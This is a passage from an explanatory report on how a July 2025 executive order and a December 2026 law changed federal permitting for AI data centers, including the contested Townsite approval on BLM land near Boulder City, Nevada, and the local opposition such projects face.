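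The Corps has the better argument about the new wording. Filling half an acre does much the same damage to a wetland whether the developer is building a data center or a shopping center. Data centers were also using streamlined permits before the change. Willson reported in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (2026) that an Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio, got one in August 2025 with no opportunity for public comment.

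NRDC's objection to the pipeline permit may matter more for data centers that burn gas on site. Nationwide Permit 12 limits a pipeline's impact at each water crossing separately, so a long pipeline can cross many streams and stay within the limit at each one even if the total damage is considerable.

Many data centers need no federal water permit. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act's protection of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to protected waters. No exact count exists of the data centers that avoid permits as a result. A POLITICO analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026, reported by Willson, found at least 26 data centers with streamlined permits and dozens more being built without a wetlands permit. The records may miss others, because developers in dry states may never contact the Corps.

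In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site of more than 600 acres for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank withdrew their permit request after concluding that the wetlands there were no longer federally regulated. For a project like this, the 2023 ruling matters much more than the January permits, which only help developers who still need federal permission.

### Air permits

*Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) reports that EPA moved on July 28, 2026, to take data center power plants out of the Acid Rain Program through guidance on plants that are not connected to the grid. The program requires power plants to hold an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emit and to monitor their emissions. Natural gas contains little sulfur, so the owner of a gas plant would probably save more on monitoring than on allowances.

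Guidance can take effect immediately, but it only explains how EPA reads the existing rules, and a court could disagree. It also does not exempt a plant from air permits. Crusoe's campus in Abilene, which the White House said would run on its own gas plant and batteries, looks like a project the guidance could help. The PORTS campus may not benefit, since its plans include grid upgrades.

EPA has proposed letting developers start some construction before they have an air permit, but it has not finalized the proposals. The Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get a permit before it starts building a major new source of air pollution. How much any change helps will depend on which parts of a site count as the source. The gas turbines and backup generators at a data center emit pollution, but the server hall beside them emits almost none. A developer who could build the hall while waiting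 for a permit for the turbines might save months, but would risk owning a hall without a power supply if the permit never came. State and local agencies also issue permits under the Clean Air Act, and their requirements may apply more broadly than federal ones, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A change in the federal rules may therefore help less in some states than in others.

### Energy Department and military sites

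On federal land, a developer can lease a large site from the government and can avoid local zoning. The project also becomes subject to NEPA, which might not apply if it were built on private land.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. For military land, the order refers to 10 U.S.C. 2667, a law on leasing defense property, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Fast-Pass for AI Data Centers on Uncle Sam's Land*. E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center* reported that the administration was working to put data centers on both Energy Department and military land. The first approval on land run by the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) soon ran into trouble.

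### The Townsite data center

The Townsite project site is in Eldorado Valley, near Boulder City, Nevada. In 2023, BLM held a virtual public meeting, completed an environmental assessment and approved a small solar plant there, but the developer, Townsite Solar 2, did not build it. In November 2025, the company asked BLM to change the approval from a solar plant to a data center, according to the *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026) that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, filed jointly with the Sierra Club.

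The company had also discussed leasing a neighboring parcel from the city, which estimated a minimum initial lease value of $1.47 million. According to Outdoor Life's *First AI Data Center Approved on Federal Public Land*, the city's planning commission voted unanimously against a data center there, and the company withdrew its request. With federal land, the company no longer needed to lease from the city, and the city would get no lease payments.

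The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved the Townsite data center on June 26, 2026, without a new environmental assessment or a public comment period. It used a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a finding that an earlier study, in this case of a solar project, already covers a new proposal. BLM reasoned that the two projects had the same parent company, location and roads, and that both were industrial uses connected to outside infrastructure. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026) called the approval "consistent with" the July 2025 order. The order encourages speed, but it could not make the solar study adequate for a data center.

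The projects had little in common beyond the site. The data center would have four buildings with 300,000 square feet, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). The table combines that article's figures with those from the environmental groups' appeal and *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), an analysis by the energy law firm Beatty Wozniak.

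| | Solar project (2023) | Data center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Generates up to 19 MW | Designed for 167 MW of demand |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 MW | 70 MW |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | More than 560 acre-feet, according to the appeal |
| Water for operation | 2 to 3 acre-feet a year | About 2.2 acre-feet a year, plus a one-time fill of the cooling system |

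The groups' figure for construction water is doubtful. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, and their total equals 500,000 gallons a day for a year. Outdoor Life, citing the Nevada Current, put the total at about 900,000 gallons, or less than three acre-feet. If the lower figure is right, the data center would need less construction water than the solar plant. An environmental assessment of the data center could have established the correct figure before BLM made its decision.

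The city council voted unanimously on July 14 to appeal, and the environmental groups filed their own appeal by July 27, according to The Nevadan. Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing a federally-approved data center* (2026) quotes the city as saying the data center would draw three times as much power as Boulder City and connect to the same substation. The city also argued that federal land law required BLM to consult it and that BLM had failed to do so. The environmental groups said the whole site is habitat for the threatened Mojave desert tortoise.

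The appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the department that Burgum heads. On September 1, 2026, Administrative Judge David Gunter granted a stay, which stops the project while the board considers the appeals. He found that the appellants were likely to win their argument that the data center was not "substantially the same" as the solar plant. Unlike a solar plant, a data center takes power from the grid instead of adding to it, and its design and environmental effects are also different.

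The board also criticized BLM for giving the construction time for both projects as "12 to 18 months", which hid the fact that the data center would take 50% longer to build. The board gave the developer some credit for promising to follow industry best practices and limit light pollution, but did not accept these promises as a substitute for studying the data center's effects.

The board then weighed the harm a stay might do and treated the developer's financial losses as the result of a temporary delay, according to Beatty Wozniak. Gunter accepted that AI infrastructure was important to the country, but found that neither BLM nor the developer had shown that this data center was particularly important to building it. Under this reasoning, other developers relying on the July order could need evidence about their own projects as well as a national policy in favor of data centers.

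BLM had until September 21 to respond. The board does not appear to have issued a final ruling by early December. On December 2, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) described the project as still facing legal and environmental scrutiny. The board could still uphold the approval. If it rules against BLM, the agency could study the data center properly and approve it again, because the board objected to the review, not the project.

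The shortcut may already have delayed the developer. Beatty Wozniak advises companies to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal of this kind. If BLM had started an environmental assessment when the company applied in November 2025, it could have finished around the end of 2026. Opponents could have appealed that decision too, but without their best argument.

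## How industry and environmental groups responded, and whether building sped up

Most groups that responded in July 2025 commented on the AI Action Plan, or on the plan and the order together. They gave their views on the permitting policy in general, but few discussed the order's specific terms.

### Reactions when Trump signed the order

The Data Center Coalition is a lobbying group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its president, Josh Levi, said in the group's *AI Action Plan Statement* that the plan contained many of its recommendations. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*, the coalition had asked in March 2025 for access to federal land, support for power plants at data centers, an overhaul of NEPA and faster water permits. It also wanted the deadline for suing agencies over energy project permits cut from six years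 to five months, which only Congress could do.

Levi supported the plan, calling faster permitting "critical to keeping pace with skyrocketing demand" and saying a strong domestic data center industry would protect national security and American leadership in AI. If permits held up American sites for years, China would have time to catch up. A predictable permitting timetable could help developers even if it were no shorter, because they order turbines and reserve grid connections long before a site opens. The telecommunications company Lumen also welcomed the plan, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, and said that removing regulatory barriers would help build the networks AI needs.

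Even supporters did not think the White House could solve the problem alone. Levi's statement also asked for more transmission lines, faster grid connections and secure supplies of components. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone", as quoted in the institute's *Trump’s AI action plan calls for dispatchable resources and grid upgrades*. Lambermont wanted Congress to change the main environmental laws for all kinds of projects.

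Power producers were divided largely by fuel. Groups representing the industries Trump favors praised the plan, which did not mention wind or solar, E&E News reported. On July 17, 2025, six days before the order, the American Clean Power Association protested the Interior Department's new reviews for wind and solar projects in its *ACP Statement on Lengthy New Review Procedures from DOI for Energy Projects* (2025). Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, called the reviews "a bewildering departure" from the promise to compete with China on AI. The administration was offering faster permits to gas and nuclear plants while adding steps for solar farms that could serve the same data centers.

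The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA) continued to oppose the administration's tariffs and subsidy cuts, but in November 2025 it backed two federal efforts to connect large projects to the grid faster, according to E&E News' *Solar industry backs Trump’s AI grid plans*. In comments to the Department of Energy, SEIA (2025) argued that every energy source should help power AI. Data center companies also had an interest in clean power. Bisnow's *Trump Order Imperils Billions In Clean Energy Projects* reported that the Data Center Coalition was relieved when Congress delayed the end of clean energy tax credits instead of ending them at once.

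Environmental groups objected most strongly to gas plants near people's homes. The Southern Environmental Law Center pointed to South Memphis, where residents alleged that Elon Musk's AI company had run gas turbines for more than a year without the proper permits. Amanda Garcia, a senior attorney at the center, told Inside Climate News that the turbines release smog-forming pollution and formaldehyde near predominantly Black neighborhoods. *Trump's AI plan is a massive handout to gas and chemical companies* quotes Judith Barish of CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of labor and environmental groups, as calling it "horrifying" that the order told the EPA to modify rules under four pollution laws.

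Other critics focused on electricity bills. S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025) quotes Laurie Williams of the Sierra Club as saying the administration was using data centers as "an excuse" to bail out fossil fuels, which would raise bills and make the grid less reliable. The consumer group Public Citizen said households would subsidize cheap power for technology companies. That could happen, but the order does not change electricity rates. Climate Power's *Losing the AI Race* used the administration's argument against it, saying that blocking wind, solar and batteries was "ceding the future to Beijing".

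Critics also expected the public to lose its chance to comment on projects. Inside Climate News reported that environmentalists were particularly worried about a nationwide water permit that would let developers build without first notifying the public. The Army Corps of Engineers did not allow this, but the Bureau of Land Management approved the Townsite data center in Nevada without a comment period.

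Even Tray Abney, a lobbyist for the pro-industry Nevada Data Center Alliance, criticized Townsite. He said the public should have a say in what happens on public land, according to the Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public’s scrutiny*. He understood why a developer would take the easier route, but said it left local governments with a data center they had not wanted and "none of the benefits".

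### What holds data centers back

The order is based on the assumption that federal permits are a major cause of delay. Three people who follow the industry disagreed in *Trump Is Losing the Battle With Public Opinion on Data Centers*, an August 2026 NOTUS news article. One of them, Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connections and supply chains all tend to delay projects more than federal permits do. He had seen little or no change in permitting overall since the order.

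Staci Pies of INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, said developers need more time to learn what a community wants and reach an agreement with it. Her view deserves some weight because companies like those INCOMPAS represents would gain from lighter federal rules. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said most of the permits a data center needs are local, and that growing opposition had slowed approvals over the previous six months.

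Grid connections can delay a project by as much as six or seven years, according to NOTUS. A faster wetlands permit does not help much if the developer then waits years for power. Federal regulators have tried to speed up grid connections, but regional grid operators would have to change their own rules for connecting data centers.

The vast majority of canceled data centers had failed to get a permit from a town, county or state, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), which draws on the news outlet's own project-tracking service. By late November 2026, developers had canceled more than 100 projects that year, worth over $260 billion, after significant local opposition. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites a broader measure from Data Center Watch, which counted at least 106 projects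 that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first half of the year.

These counts cover what stops projects and may miss what only delays them, such as a federal permit that arrives a year late or a long wait for a grid connection. They are therefore better evidence for West's point about local opposition than for Schifman's ranking of all the causes of delay. Federal approval also matters more for the interstate pipelines and long transmission lines that supply data centers than for the buildings themselves.

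Most lawsuits over data centers also concern local decisions, according to *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In one Virginia case, a court threw out three rezonings because the county had advertised proposed ordinances before the public could inspect them and had allowed too little time for comment. A federal order could not have fixed those errors. Developers have also sued local governments over moratoria, and in several cases the government repealed its moratorium or settled.

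### Whether building sped up

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, told NOTUS that the record for a data center's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since late 2024. He saw no "clear acceleration" after the administration's executive orders, but said building might have slowed without them.

Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold in a year. Even if the largest data center a year after the order had three times the capacity of the largest when Trump signed it, that growth would only match the earlier trend.

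Cottier's observation has no comparison case, since nobody can observe the same industry without the order. The period from late 2024 to August 2026 also covers only about three doublings, so a modest change of pace would be hard to detect. Record-setting sites may not be typical, so a permit could help dozens of ordinary data centers without affecting the largest one.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the revised nationwide permits and the first FAST-41 coverage for data centers date only from March to June 2026. A data center that set a record by August 2026 must have been planned and mostly built before these tools could have made much difference. Cottier's data is therefore good evidence against a quick boost to building, but almost no guide to what the new permitting tools will do.

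A better test would compare data centers that need federal permits with similar ones that don't. If only those needing permits started moving faster after March 2026, the order would be a plausible cause. Two FAST-41 projects are too few for this comparison, and neither has been built.

### Whether bypassing communities feeds opposition

NOTUS argues that the administration's efforts to speed up construction are fueling the local opposition that can stop it. The best evidence comes from Boulder City, near the Townsite project. Lisa LaPlante, the city's communications manager, said residents had become more outspoken since the federal approval and were raising new questions. The city had expected about $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes from a data center on its own land, according to the Boulder City Review. Under the federal approval, the city must still provide emergency services and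 some utilities.

Building on federal land can also create problems for local officials who support a project. Heatmap reported that leaders in McCracken County, Kentucky, supported a data center on federal land but lost leverage to negotiate community benefits.

An effect on national opinion is much harder to show. In late 2026, Heatmap's polling found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. But fewer than 1% of proposed data centers are on federal land, so few people have seen the federal government override a local refusal. Over the same year, disputes broke out in hundreds of towns, and data centers became a major issue in the midterm elections. People also worried about electricity bills, noise and water use, and could have turned against data centers without hearing of the order.

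The order was also probably in force during both polls. Trump signed it in July 2025, so if Heatmap took its earlier poll that autumn, the figure was still 42% some months after the signing. Later federal actions could have contributed to the rise, but their effect cannot be distinguished from that of other changes using the two percentages alone.

West suggests that people oppose data centers because they do not trust Trump on the environment and dislike his frequent meetings with technology billionaires. That may explain some of the opposition, but NOTUS describes skepticism of data centers as bipartisan. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a Trump supporter, announced a moratorium until state regulators could audit every project.

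Opposition to data centers has led to legal restrictions. Local governments adopted 80 moratoria in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025, according to a tracker that Arnold & Porter cites. Liu and colleagues report that in November's elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 total bans. They also report that Democrats who had campaigned on pauses or restrictions won governorships in at least nine states.

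The administration has sometimes treated local objections as mistaken. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called concerns about data centers "overblown", and Trump told an audience, "You can't fight it." Some companies have been more conciliatory. Amazon stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about its planned projects, and Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer towns more visible benefits such as roads and schools. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues that the US needs public support for data centers to keep its lead in AI. If so, overriding local opposition to build a few months sooner could weaken the country's position against China.

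### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has since changed some of the laws that the order could only tell agencies to work around. The Senate approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in November 2026. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*). Trump signed it on December 3 (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Major business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported it.

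The act affects data centers in four main ways, according to Heatmap:

- **Transmission.** Utilities and grid operators must plan and build a much larger grid. The federal government also gains more power to approve large transmission lines.
- **Costs and reporting.** Data center developers must pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need, so other customers do not bear the cost if a project fails. Large computing facilities must report their energy use to the federal government, and states can set stricter payment rules.
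- **Gas pipelines.** States have less power to block pipelines under the Clean Water Act, and permits under that law can last ten years instead of five.
- **Reviews and lawsuits.** The act narrows reviews under NEPA and historic preservation law, limits the scope of wetlands permitting, and makes it harder for a new administration to undo permits that an earlier one lawfully granted.

The act also cuts the time for suing over energy projects to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). In March 2025, the Data Center Coalition had requested a nearly identical limit of five months. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) gives the act's review deadlines as one and two years, the same as NEPA's existing deadlines.

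The payment rules turn part of the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge into a legal duty for the largest technology companies. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that the rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise total project costs by 10%, according to Heatmap.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", but strongly supported its transmission section. In October a coalition of 185 groups urged congressional leaders to reject the bill. Camden Weber called it "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers" in the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), and predicted more gas plants polluting the air and more pressure on water supplies. Lavelle's *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (2026) reported that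 opponents also feared the bill would lock in the administration's decisions on federal land.

Supporters replied that the bill was tough on data centers. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who sponsored it, said it would "end data center free-loading", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, argued that outdated and uncertain rules had kept clean power off the grid. Some supporters even said the bill would not help data centers at all, a claim that Heatmap rejects. Lower legal risk and faster power line construction would help a developer that can afford the new charges.

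Earthjustice's objection is strongest on gas. Developers have announced more than 150 gigawatts of gas plants at data center sites, but only about 5 gigawatts are operating and another 16 are under construction. Building all the planned plants would raise emissions from US power generation by about 10% over 2025 levels, according to a BloombergNEF estimate that Liu and colleagues cite. Easier pipeline permits could lead developers to build more of these plants, while faster grid connections could make many of them unnecessary, as Whitehouse wants. The act lets developers choose between on-site gas and the grid, and the payment rules give them some reason to stay off the grid.

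The act's effect will depend largely on how agencies carry it out. Whitehouse and other Democrats promised close oversight, partly because they want the act to help renewable energy. On December 2, the day before the signing, EPA released a separate rule sharply limiting states' oversight of pipelines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

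The act does not override local zoning or prevent states and towns from imposing moratoria, so opponents keep their most effective tools. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club attorney challenging gas plants planned for Meta's data center in Louisiana, told Liu and colleagues that the act would not slow local opposition to such projects. That challenge relies heavily on state law.
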